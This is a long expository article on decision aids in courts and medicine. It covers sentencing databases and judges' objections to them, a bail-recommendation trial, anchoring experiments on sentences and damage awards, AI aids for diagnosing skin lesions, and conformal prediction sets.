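Changes in the law also complicate the averages. An amendment to the guidelines abolished "departures", a formal way of going outside the suggested range (U.S. Sentencing Commission quarterly report, 2026). JSIN uses five years of data, so its averages will for some time combine sentences from before and after the change.

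Some Asian courts have built related tools. In Japan, the panels of professional and lay judges that have decided serious criminal cases since 2009 can consult a database that charts sentences in comparable cases. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in 2020 to search for similar cases when handling certain types of litigation, including those where the legal rules are unclear. That year, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced a program that recommends a sentence.

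### The judges' objections

The oldest objection is that every case is unique. Tata describes how Scotland's senior judges long distrusted any general sentencing policy, which they thought would undermine judicial independence and individual justice. They also avoided taking a public position on the "going rate" for a crime. The criminologist Roger Hood had already answered this objection in 1962, arguing that the experience judges value can help with a new case only if that case is comparable in some respects to earlier ones.

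In their 1996 article, Tata and colleagues add that a case has lost much of its uniqueness by the time a judge hears it. Police officers choose which facts to record, and prosecutors write the charges in standard forms. The judge therefore receives a simplified version of events, which is easier to compare with other cases.

These replies show that comparison is possible, but they don't show that a particular database compares the right things. Tata and colleagues make this criticism themselves. The name of an offence is often a poor guide to how serious it was, and the same factor can mean different things in different cases. A burglar's clean record may be a reason for leniency, while an accountant's may have persuaded a client to hand over the money. A system that takes the same amount off the sentence for every clean record would miss this difference.

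A second objection is that statistics omit the reasons for a sentence. In *Wong* (2001), the High Court of Australia rejected a lower court's scheme that linked sentences for importing heroin mainly to the weight of the drug. Three of the judges wrote that statistics alone are of little use to a judge who does not know why the earlier sentences were chosen. In *Hili* (2010), the court held that tables and graphs of past federal sentences wrongly suggest that a judge's task is to find the right place for the present case on the graph. In *Pham* (2015), it found that judges sentencing for federal crimes should consider practice across Australia, so a database covering one state would be too narrow.

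Judges' notes, like those in the Scottish system, partly address this objection. A judge considering 24 months for the burglar could open the cases that led to 18, 24 and 36 months and see whether the reasons apply. That takes only a few minutes with eleven cases. With several hundred, most judges would read a few at most and see the rest only as statistics.

A third worry is that judges will come to treat the usual sentence on a chart as the required one. Supporters reply that judges don't have to consult the chart or follow it. In Scotland, judges saw the system as a way to protect their discretion from the stricter guidelines that ministers wanted.

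A Japanese case shows how past sentences can influence new ones without being binding. A panel had given two parents 15 years each for an assault that killed their young daughter, although prosecutors had asked for only 10. In 2014 Japan's Supreme Court reduced the terms to 10 years for the father and 8 for the mother. It accepted that panels may depart from past sentencing patterns, but required them to give specific and convincing reasons. That rule protects defendants from arbitrarily harsh sentences. But a panel then needs a better argument for an unusual sentence than for a usual one, which is a problem if the usual sentence is wrong, as it was in the *Dalgliesh* incest case.

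The worry about tariffs is hard to reconcile with the failures in Scotland and Canada. Gormley and colleagues observe that judges liked the Scottish system because it was voluntary, but that this also meant nobody could make judges consult it or clerks maintain it. Judges may forget a chart that has no authority, but if an appeal court endorses it, it may become the tariff they feared. A possible middle course is to require judges to look at the record but not to justify every departure from it.

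Some critics also fear that databases make sentencing less human. Hutton (2013), who helped develop the Scottish system, argues in *From intuition to database*, a history of that system, that such accounts exaggerate the technology's effect. Researchers, officials, judges and court staff shaped the database together, and its categories came from their discussions. This fairly describes a system designed with judges over ten years, but it would apply less well to a product that a court simply bought.

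### Choice, ownership and public access

Tata's research, as summarised by the University of Strathclyde, stresses the importance of judges' control. Judges wanted to choose their own search criteria and see both statistics and text. They were unlikely to accept an AI that gave them an answer. This finding dates from the 1990s, when such systems mostly followed fixed rules, so it is weak evidence of how judges would respond to current AI. However, judges may well still want that control.

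Judges need a say in the system itself as well as choice over the search. Tata recommended that judges, sentencing scholars, court managers and IT specialists run it together, and predicted that it would fail if handed to a court's IT department. The reason is partly practical, because running the system involves sentencing questions, such as whether to group a burglary of an empty holiday home with burglaries of occupied houses.

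Public access was the most contested point. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges in Scotland's lower courts expressed interest in using the High Court's database or having one like it. The senior judges never decided to open it to the public, saying it was still a pilot project. Tata later told the Irish committee that this was one of the key reasons the system lost momentum. If lawyers can run the same search as the judge, they can bring the results to court, which gives the judge a reason to look at them even if no rule requires it.

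Access would also make errors easier to find. A defence lawyer has a strong incentive to notice that an armed robbery has been grouped with the burglaries, which a judge with many hearings may miss. Lawyers would search selectively for cases that help their side, as the parties did in *Jutzi-Johnson*, but each side could at least check the other's search.

Tata and colleagues also think good data could improve public confidence by correcting the common belief that judges are more lenient than they are. But the data might also show that sentences for some crimes are lower than the public would want, so a court that publishes its records should be ready for either result.

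### A single recommendation on bail

Some courts already give judges a single recommendation, though usually about bail rather than the final sentence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomized trial of one such system in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released before trial (cash bail) or can go free on a signed promise. The system, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some other information into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

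The researchers computed a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen one. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim.

The judge's mistakes were hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released without it. Randomization let the researchers compare the judge's errors with and without recommendations, even though they could not count all the errors in either group. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would commit no crime if released. Without recommendations, the judge releases 600 people who then commit no crime. With recommendations, the judge releases 620. The number of harmless people who had to post bail must then have fallen by 20, whatever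 the unknown number is.

The recommendations changed some decisions but did not make them measurably better. The judge agreed with the system about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation, give or take roughly 4 points. The overall error rate, unnecessary cash bail and releases followed by a new crime did not change significantly. The judge still overruled the system in more than a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient, and there was no clear sign that seeing the recommendations helped the judge decide which to overrule.

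The system did worse on its own. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. For non-white arrestees, the system's overall error rate was also significantly higher than that of the judge working without it. Across all cases, the judge was clearly better for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better, and the system was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

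Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. Current models are much more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform. But even a far better model would have had only a short list of facts about each person, while the judge could also consider what happened at the hearing.

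The researchers found that advice might help only in cases where people had fairly high risk scores and a warning of possible violence. Showing the recommendation in those cases alone would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. In most cases, the best policy on these data was not to show the judge a recommendation.

The trial provides stronger evidence than any of the sentencing databases did, but it does not show that a chart would have done better, because it had no group in which the judge saw what had happened to similar people after release. It also took place in only one county, and a bail decision, unlike a sentence, depends heavily on a prediction that later events can partly check.

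### Use, influence and consistency

Few figures show how often people used the databases. In New South Wales, log-ins grew steadily in the early years, but Tata and colleagues noted in 1996 that nobody had systematically evaluated the system. Ireland's website had more than 8,900 visits from 50 countries in 2011, according to the University of Strathclyde, but that figure doesn't separate Irish judges from other visitors, such as students, journalists and lawyers. The Scottish developers' accounts describe judges' interest and its decline but don't count searches.

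Even an exact count of how often judges consulted the chart would not show whether it affected their sentences. A judge might consult it in every case and change nothing, or consult it once and remember the median for years. Tata found that the flexibility judges valued made the effect harder to measure, because two judges could search the same database differently and see different patterns.

These systems were mainly meant to make sentencing more consistent, but none of them had a trial like Dane County's to test whether they did. Comparing sentences from before and after a launch would be hard to interpret, because laws, judges and crimes change too. A narrower spread of sentences wouldn't prove success either, because it could result from judges treating different crimes more alike. For example, the spread would shrink if judges went from giving about 8 months for minor burglaries and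 24 for serious ones to giving 11 and 17.

A better test would give many judges the same case files and randomly assign each judge to see a chart of past sentences, a recommendation or nothing. If the chart worked, the judges who saw it would agree more on the sentence for each burglary while keeping the difference between sentences for minor and serious burglaries.

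## Giving a number: one figure or the spread

Research on anchoring comes close to that test. Psychologists give people the same question but different numbers, then measure how far apart the answers are. Judges, prosecutors and trainee lawyers took part in some of these experiments. Most experiments used a single number, but a few with volunteers acting as jurors also used ranges and lists of past awards.

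### Why a number pulls on a judgment

In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a wheel of fortune gave each participant either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

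In the oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, people start from the number, move away from it and stop too soon. A judge who thinks any term from 15 to 21 months would suit the burglar would move up from 12 months and stop at 15, or down from 36 and stop at 21. But Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?* that this can't explain the influence of a number that already seems acceptable, because nobody has a reason to move away from it. The explanation also implies that people in a hurry would end up closer to the number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, in four studies with 898 people, and found no such effect. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they still expect some model of adjustment to succeed.

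Another explanation is selective recall, in which considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. A judge who asks whether 36 months would be right may think of the burglar's earlier convictions, while one who asks about 6 months may think of the burglar's youth. Each then bases the sentence on a lopsided selection of the facts. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, 2006) found some support for this, because incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high number. In 2019, however, Harris and colleagues reported failing to replicate one of the theory's key results.

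People may also treat the number as information, often rightly. A prosecutor who asks for 34 months knows the case and the courts, so the demand is some evidence of what is reasonable. The median of eleven comparable sentences may be better evidence, so a judge who moves towards it has not necessarily made a mistake.

A number could also change how people use the scale without changing what they think of the case. After a judge has seen 36 months, 15 months sounds short, so the judge may pick a higher figure to express the same view of the burglary. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes a finding from research on civil claims that fits this idea. When plaintiffs demanded more money, mock jurors awarded more, but they did not think the plaintiffs had suffered more. The paper concludes that the evidence favours neither this explanation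 nor selective recall, and that each may account for part of the effect.

### How researchers measure the pull

The anchoring index compares two groups that saw different numbers:

**anchoring index = gap between the groups' average answers ÷ gap between the numbers they saw**

An index of 0% means the number made no difference, and 100% means the answers moved as far apart as the numbers. In the wheel experiment, the median answers were 20 points apart and the numbers 55 points apart, so the index was 36%. If each answer is a weighted average of the person's own view and the number, with weight *w* on the number, the index equals *w*. The judges in the earlier example, who each moved 30% of the way towards the displayed median, would have an index of 30%.

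The index is an average, so it can hide differences between people. An index of 50% could mean that everyone went halfway, or that half copied the number and half ignored it. The index is also misleading when one of the numbers is absurd. If judges gave sentences 12 months longer after seeing 1,200 months than after seeing 12, the index would be only 1%, even though the sentences might have doubled.

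Researchers who combine many experiments usually express the gap between groups in standard deviations instead. If sentences have a standard deviation of 8 months, as in the burglary example, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 4 months.

### Lawyers and loaded dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked lawyers to sentence a fictitious woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The lawyers read the file and the relevant law, and then saw a prosecutor's demand of either 3 or 9 months on probation. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence. In one experiment, the participants were judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience, and they were told that the demand was a random number. Their sentences still averaged about 4 months after the low demand and 6 after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does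 Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*.

Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in another experiment the lawyers produced it themselves by rolling dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give 3 or 9. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said that the result was irrelevant to their decision. But in Kahneman's retelling, as reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, the average sentence was 5 months after a 3 and 8 months after a 9. If Kahneman rounded both averages to the nearest month, the true index could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. Kahneman also says that experienced judges rolled the dice, whereas Englich's review describes the participants as junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases.

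An earlier experiment used a more serious crime and larger numbers. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter from Englich's research group, reports that judges averaging more than 15 years' experience considered a demand for a sentence of either 12 or 34 months, made by someone who was not a legal expert. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer.

| Participants | Numbers seen | Gap between average sentences | Anchoring index |
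|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced judges, demand from a non-expert | 12 or 34 months | Almost 8 months | About 36% |
| Judges and prosecutors, demand described as random | 3 or 9 months | About 2 months | About 33% |
| Junior lawyers who rolled loaded dice | 3 or 9 months | About 3 months | About 50% |

Englich reports that in these experiments the effect biased experienced judges' sentences as much as junior lawyers', and the only difference was that the judges felt more certain of theirs. Defence lawyers also moved their own proposals towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing.

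In the shoplifting experiments, the lawyers had to compare the demand with their own view before they chose a sentence. Someone who glances at a median on a screen may not make that comparison, so an adviser's number could have a weaker effect. But a judge who checks a provisional sentence against a sentencing chart is making the same comparison as the lawyers.

### How well the findings have held up

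These experiments were small: Bystranowski and colleagues list 52 participants for the dice experiment and 39 for the one with judges and prosecutors. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 lawyers and law students. The judgments of people who saw a number differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations, and the judgments of groups that saw high and low numbers differed by 0.91. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs that some weak results had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller.

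The results for people with legal training varied widely. International arbitrators who saw a high number differed from those who saw a low one by 1.75 standard deviations in one experiment, but by only 0.03 in a comparison from another. Englich also studied trainee lawyers who read that a spectator had shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The effect was 0.92 in one comparison. In another it was 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary signs that legal expertise and the relevance of the number can change the size of the effect.

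A larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from many fields. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations and remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias. But random numbers had a weaker effect or none, and incentives and attempts to counter anchoring also seemed to reduce the effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, note that later studies of the prices people would pay or accept found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones.

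The claim that dice can sway a lawyer is therefore less well supported than its fame suggests. But an adviser's number comes from real cases, not a roll of the dice, so a judge has good reason to take it seriously. The danger is that a number from a badly chosen pool of cases looks just as relevant as one from a good pool.

It's unclear from real court files how strong the pull is outside the laboratory. Englich cites two analyses in which judges' sentences closely followed prosecutors' demands. But prosecutors ask for longer sentences in worse cases, so demands and sentences would rise together even if judges ignored the demands.

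### Whether a range pulls less

Suppose an adviser shows a judge "9 to 18 months" instead of "12 months". If people treat numbers as information, they should take a wide range as a sign that past judges disagreed and rely on it less, as Bavli's theory of comparable-case guidance assumes. If numbers bring matching facts to mind, the judge should think of reasons for leniency at the low end and reasons for severity at the high end, and so recall a more balanced set of facts. If people start from a number and adjust too little, a judge who starts from 18 months, the top of the range, would end up higher than one who starts from 12.

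But a range contains two anchors, and the second may not do much to weaken the first. Bystranowski and colleagues, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, write that when a defendant answers a plaintiff's demand with a lower figure, it helps to some extent but does not substantially reduce the effect of the original demand.

In an early test of ranges in 1997, Michael Saks and colleagues had people set awards for pain and suffering in personal injury cases. They compared several forms of guidance based on past awards, including an average, an interval and a set of examples. According to Bavli and Mozer, awards varied less when people saw the interval, the examples, or the average and the interval together, and the size of the awards changed little or not at all. Bavli and Mozer don't list the average alone among the successful forms.

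The cap worked poorly and sometimes made awards larger or more variable. Lawmakers intend a cap as a limit, but someone valuing a minor injury may take it as a hint about what injuries are worth. An adviser that shows only the maximum past sentence could have the same effect.

Saks and colleagues used pilot studies to choose past awards that suited each case. Their experiment therefore supports showing a range drawn from suitable awards, but they did not test what happens when the awards are unsuitable.

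### A trial with good and bad guidance

Bavli and Mozer tested that with a final sample of 5,458 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read a short description of one of two cases. In the first, a carmaker had hidden a defect in its airbags, and a driver suffered a severe brain injury when they failed to open. Participants given this case had to set punitive damages. In the second, a company had dumped waste in a river, polluting the drinking water of a 29-year-old woman who was dying of cancer, and participants had to put a value on her pain and suffering.

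For each case, one group saw no past awards and ten groups saw some form of guidance from earlier cases, which they could use or ignore. That made 22 groups of about 250 people. The guidance took the form of an average, a range or a list of five awards. It was either accurate or deliberately skewed, and the awards behind it were either close together or far apart. The accurate sets centred on the median award in a pilot study with no guidance. The skewed sets centred on a lower figure, the 30th percentile of the pilot awards. The airbag groups saw these figures:

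| Past awards | Average | Range | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, narrow | $1 million | $500,000 to $1 million | $500,000; $500,000; $1 million; $1 million; $1 million |
| Accurate, wide | $1 million | $10,000 to $10 million | $10,000; $52,500; $1 million; $5 million; $10 million |
| Skewed, narrow | $100,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $50,000; $50,000; $100,000; $100,000; $100,000 |
| Skewed, wide | $100,000 | $1,000 to $1 million | $1,000; $5,250; $100,000; $500,000; $1 million |

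Guidance made enormous awards much rarer. In the airbag case, the share of jurors who awarded $50 million or more fell from 5.2% without guidance to 0.9% with it. In the cancer case, the share who awarded $100 million or more fell from 4.1% to 1.3%. Bavli and Mozer also measured error as the average squared distance from the median award of the unguided group. All three forms of guidance reduced this error in both cases, even when the past awards were skewed.

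The form of display generally made no significant difference, though the average tended to narrow the spread of awards more than the range or the list. Bavli and Mozer suggest that people who saw only one figure may have assumed that past juries had agreed. They also warn that other variation in the data may have hidden real differences between the forms. Still, a range is also an anchor, and their trial gives no reason to think that people will judge more independently if an adviser replaces "$1 million" with "$500,000 to $1 million".

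How far apart the past awards were mattered more than the form of the guidance. Skewed guidance lowered awards, and a narrow skewed set lowered them more than a wide one. Bavli and Mozer report this difference on a logarithmic scale, as 0.67 in the airbag case and 0.52 in the cancer case. If they used natural logarithms, typical awards were about 50% and 40% lower, respectively, with the narrow set than with the wide one. When the sets were accurate, narrow and wide ones led to awards of similar size.

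This fits Bavli and Chen's assumption that jurors rely less on past awards that are far apart. It is also a good reason to show the spread, which an average alone leaves out.

That result has another possible explanation. The wide skewed set in the airbag case included the accurate award, $1 million. The mean of its five awards was about $321,000, compared with $80,000 for the narrow set. Jurors may have given the wide set less weight because it was scattered, or they may simply have followed its higher numbers. The second explanation is less encouraging, because a skewed set will not always include the accurate figure.

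Bavli and Mozer's second trial, with 2,521 people, came closer to separating these explanations. It used only lists, and the awards in the skewed ones were about three times too high. The wide and narrow skewed lists had almost the same mean, so jurors could not reach a better answer just by averaging the wide one. Narrow lists again reduced the spread of punitive awards more than wide ones did. But the trial was too small to detect many effects of this kind, and it did not establish that narrow skewed lists shift awards further than wide ones.

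An adviser that accurately shows a scattered record may do little to make decisions more consistent, even if it prevents absurd ones. In the airbag case, the middle half of the unguided awards ran from $100,000 to $3 million. The middle half was wider among people who saw accurate past awards spanning $10,000 to $10 million, perhaps because the display made very low and very high awards look normal. Bavli and Mozer also suspect that the top figure in a list can raise awards.

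### Large errors and shared errors

The finding that even skewed guidance improved accuracy depends heavily on a few very large awards. In their main analysis, Bavli and Mozer counted any punitive award above $50 million as exactly $50 million, which is $49 million above the accurate figure. Thirteen of the 249 unguided jurors in the airbag case went that high, and their awards account for about 86% of the group's squared error. If all 249 had awarded $100,000, a tenth of the accurate figure, the squared error would have fallen by more than 99%.

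Guidance can therefore score well mainly because it stops a few people from choosing absurd sums, and almost any plausible number might do that. Bavli and Mozer addressed part of this problem by repeating some comparisons with a $5 million ceiling in the airbag case, and again without squaring the errors. Narrow guidance still improved accuracy, even when it was skewed.

They argue that the size of an error matters more than whether it comes from bias or from random variation. But random variation gives some plaintiffs too much and others too little, while skewed guidance tends to lower awards for everyone whose case falls in the same category. A court might reasonably accept somewhat more random variation to avoid that. Measuring accuracy against the unguided median also can't reveal the shared errors discussed earlier.

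The setting was far from a real trial. Participants earned 20 to 30 cents, read a short description and heard no evidence or arguments from lawyers. They also decided alone, while real juries deliberate. Deliberation may reduce the need for guidance, but probably not by much. Bavli and Mozer cite an earlier study by Diamond, Saks and Landsman, in which the standard deviation of pain and suffering awards fell only from 179% of the mean for individual jurors to 146% for juries.

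Guided participants were more likely to give an optional explanation of their award (78% compared with 72%). Bavli and Mozer think the past awards may have helped people reason about the amount. The past awards may also just have given people something easy to write about.

Three later experiments also found that numbers can make awards vary less. In *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions* (Hans, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a total of 1,064 mock jurors valued the pain and suffering caused by concussions. Some heard numerical guidance from the plaintiff's lawyer, which reduced the variation in awards for severe injuries in all three experiments. The guidance did not make jurors better at giving more for severe injuries than for mild ones, because they already did that well without it. These jurors could judge how bad an injury was but needed help turning that judgment into dollars. A person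 with the same difficulty may rely heavily on an adviser's figure and still form their own view of the case.

### Ranges in bargaining and advice

Research on negotiation also suggests that both ends of a range influence people. *Tandem Anchoring* (Ames and Mason, 2015) studied offers such as $7,200 to $7,600 for a used car. Across five studies, people tended to use both figures, not just the lower one, to guess the lowest price the seller would accept, and some kinds of range got the seller a better deal. This was partly because an extreme counteroffer can seem ruder after a range. People have less reason to worry about politeness when a range comes from a sentencing chart, but they may still treat both ends as information.

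People who receive advice also care about its precision. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995) found that people often accept some inaccuracy to get a more informative estimate. They may prefer a narrow interval that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. A designer could therefore be tempted to show "11 to 13 months" for the burglary because users find it more helpful, even though nine of the eleven past terms fall outside that range.

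An honest range need not put users off, however. In eleven studies, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018) found that people preferred advisers who sounded confident to those who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. So an adviser can say plainly that the middle half of past terms ran from 9 to 18 months, without apologising for the width of the range.

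The choice of range also matters, because people may take its midpoint as typical. The eleven burglary terms range from 6 to 36 months. The midpoint is 21 months, which is longer than nine of the eleven terms and nine months above the median. The middle half, 9 to 18 months, has a midpoint of 13.5 months. The problem is worse for damages, where a few awards are enormous. In Bavli and Mozer's cancer case, the wide accurate range was $200,000 to $15 million. Its midpoint was $7.6 million, but the past awards centred on $2 million. Marking the median on the range would prevent this mistake. It would also reintroduce a single figure, but people in the experiment by Saks and colleagues did well when they saw an average and an interval together.

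## Giving a diagnosis: one answer or several

A judge torn between prison terms of 9 and 18 months can settle on 13, but a doctor unsure whether a dark spot is a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has no intermediate diagnosis to choose. An adviser can name the likelier diagnosis, list several, give a probability for each, or show pictures of past patients with confirmed diagnoses.

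### Four aids for recognising skin lesions

*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several of these displays on 302 people from 41 countries. Nearly all were doctors, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. The researchers trained an image-recognition network to distinguish seven kinds of pigmented lesion, some malignant and some benign. Participants received batches of 28 images, four of each kind. They diagnosed each image first without help and then with one of four aids.

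| Aid | What participants saw | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Earlier raters' answers | The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Rose |
| Probability of malignancy | One percentage | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images | The four most similar past images for each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |

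Participants had a second look at the image with every aid but improved with only two of them, so the second look does not explain the gain. The single probability of malignancy probably failed because a figure such as 84% suggests cancer but does not show which cancer. Tschandl and colleagues think it could still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

The study had no group that saw only the network's top diagnosis, so it can't show that seven probabilities are better than a single recommendation. Participants who changed their minds almost always switched to the top diagnosis, as they might have done with a single recommendation. Participants who saw the probabilities also did about as well as the network alone, which scored 77.7% when each diagnosis counted equally.

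But the network's lower-ranked diagnoses and the probabilities also mattered, and a single recommendation would have left them out. Participants who kept a diagnosis other than the network's top one had usually picked its second or third. Participants were also more likely to switch when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs.

Less experienced participants gained the most. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident, because confident experts were usually right already. The least experienced tended to accept the network's answer even when they had been confident of a different one.

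In a smaller test, 11 doctors reassessed patients without knowing they had treated them months earlier. With the probabilities, they diagnosed 75.0% correctly, up from 55.6%. Their choice changed from surgery to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions.

### Why the similar images did not help

The images and the probabilities came from the same network and the same archive of past lesions. The network condensed what it had learned from the archive into seven probabilities. It found the images by searching the archive for the closest matches, which participants had to interpret themselves. Interpreting the images took more than three times as long and did not improve accuracy. Participants enlarged few of the images, and fewer as the test went on.

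This is evidence against mainly showing raw past cases when someone needs a quick diagnosis. A person comparing a lesion with 28 small pictures has to decide which similarities matter, and diagnosis requires the same skill. People can't use the pictures well without that skill, and may not need them if they have it.

The aid based on earlier raters' answers shows that precedent can help once someone has summarised it. It presented the range of past decisions as seven percentages, and participants improved with it, as they did with the AI's probabilities. However, the earlier raters had judged the same lesion, and their opinions are better evidence than decisions about similar lesions.

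Another weakness of the image display was that it always showed four images of each diagnosis, so participants could not learn which diagnosis was most common among similar lesions. If the 28 closest matches overall had included 19 moles and 6 melanomas, for example, participants would not have seen that useful count. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of image search might help, and mention research in which pathologists found such a search more useful when they could refine it themselves. Their participants were also answering an online challenge designed for phones, and may have had less patience than a doctor with a worrying case.

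### When the probabilities were false

In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers falsified some of the network's advice by rearranging its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis instead of the correct one. The false probabilities lowered accuracy by a median of 6.3 percentage points, whereas genuine ones had raised it by a median of 9.5. Every experience group was vulnerable, including the 14 participants with more than ten years' experience of this kind of examination, though that group was small.

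So showing several diagnoses does not protect people if the probabilities are wrong. The correct diagnosis was still on the list, but with a low probability, and doctors could not tell from the screen that this was an error. Similar images might have revealed it, because a doctor can see that a lesion looks nothing like the confirmed melanomas next to it, but the researchers did not test false advice with images. An adviser could show the probabilities and let the doctor open images for the two or three most likely diagnoses, which would add time only in doubtful cases.

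### How a prediction set works

A doctor who sees seven probabilities must decide how far down the list to look. A prediction set fixes that cutoff in advance by listing enough diagnoses to include the true one at a chosen rate. Prediction sets are usually built with conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The method works with almost any model, even one whose probabilities are unreliable.

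Suppose a clinic accepts an error rate of 10% and has 19 past cases with confirmed diagnoses that it did not use to train its model.

1. For each past case, the clinic subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. It adds one to the number of cases, which makes 20, and takes 90% of that, which is 18.
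3. It sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and picks the 18th. Suppose that score is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that one, and the doctor in effect sees a single recommendation. The size of the set therefore shows how uncertain the model is.

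If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 earlier ones, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis.

A flaw in this simple version is that the set can be empty just when the model is most uncertain. If a model spread its probability evenly over seven diagnoses, each would get about 0.14, and none would be included. A designer has to decide what the doctor sees in that case, and an empty screen could easily look like a fault.

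### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many patients, and the rate can be much lower for some groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their sets include the true diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have rare conditions, and their sets include the true diagnosis only 45% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but most patients with rare conditions get a set that omits the true diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

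The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, the past cases used to set the cut-off. With only 19 of them, a clinic's actual rate would typically be six or seven percentage points above or below 90%, compared with within about one point for 1,000. If the clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients, the old cases may no longer resemble the new ones, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

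Lists that include the right answer more often aren't always better for the user, because they usually have to be longer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which studies photo collections in which many plant and animal species are rare, illustrates this with two imaginary users. One recognises the right answer whenever the list includes it, and the other picks from the list at random. If every list has two answers and 90% of lists include the right one, the first user is right 90% of the time and the second 45%. If every list has ten answers and 99% include the right one, the first is right 99% of the time and the second about 10%. Most real users presumably fall somewhere between the two, so only experiments can show which length suits them.

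### Sets against a fixed list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from prediction sets, which are lists of answers that vary in length. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw prediction sets. The sets included the right answer about as often as the top-three lists did but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

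People were more accurate with the sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The sets did not consistently make them faster or slower.

The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Cresswell and colleagues also repeated the object task with a weaker model, which was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original. The stronger model produced more single-answer sets, and people gained much more from its sets. Today's models are more accurate than either, so on tasks like these they would usually give a single recommendation and list several answers only in hard cases.

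The trial had no group that always saw one answer, so it shows only that a variable list is better than a fixed list of three. In the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was also right more often than the people it was helping (67.2% against 59.1% for emotions). For a few kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

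### Sets against a single answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did test a single answer. The researchers divided 600 people into four groups, which saw no advice, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence scores. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Four images were ordinary. The researchers had corrupted the other twelve with effects such as blur, snow and frost, to imitate conditions absent from the model's training data.

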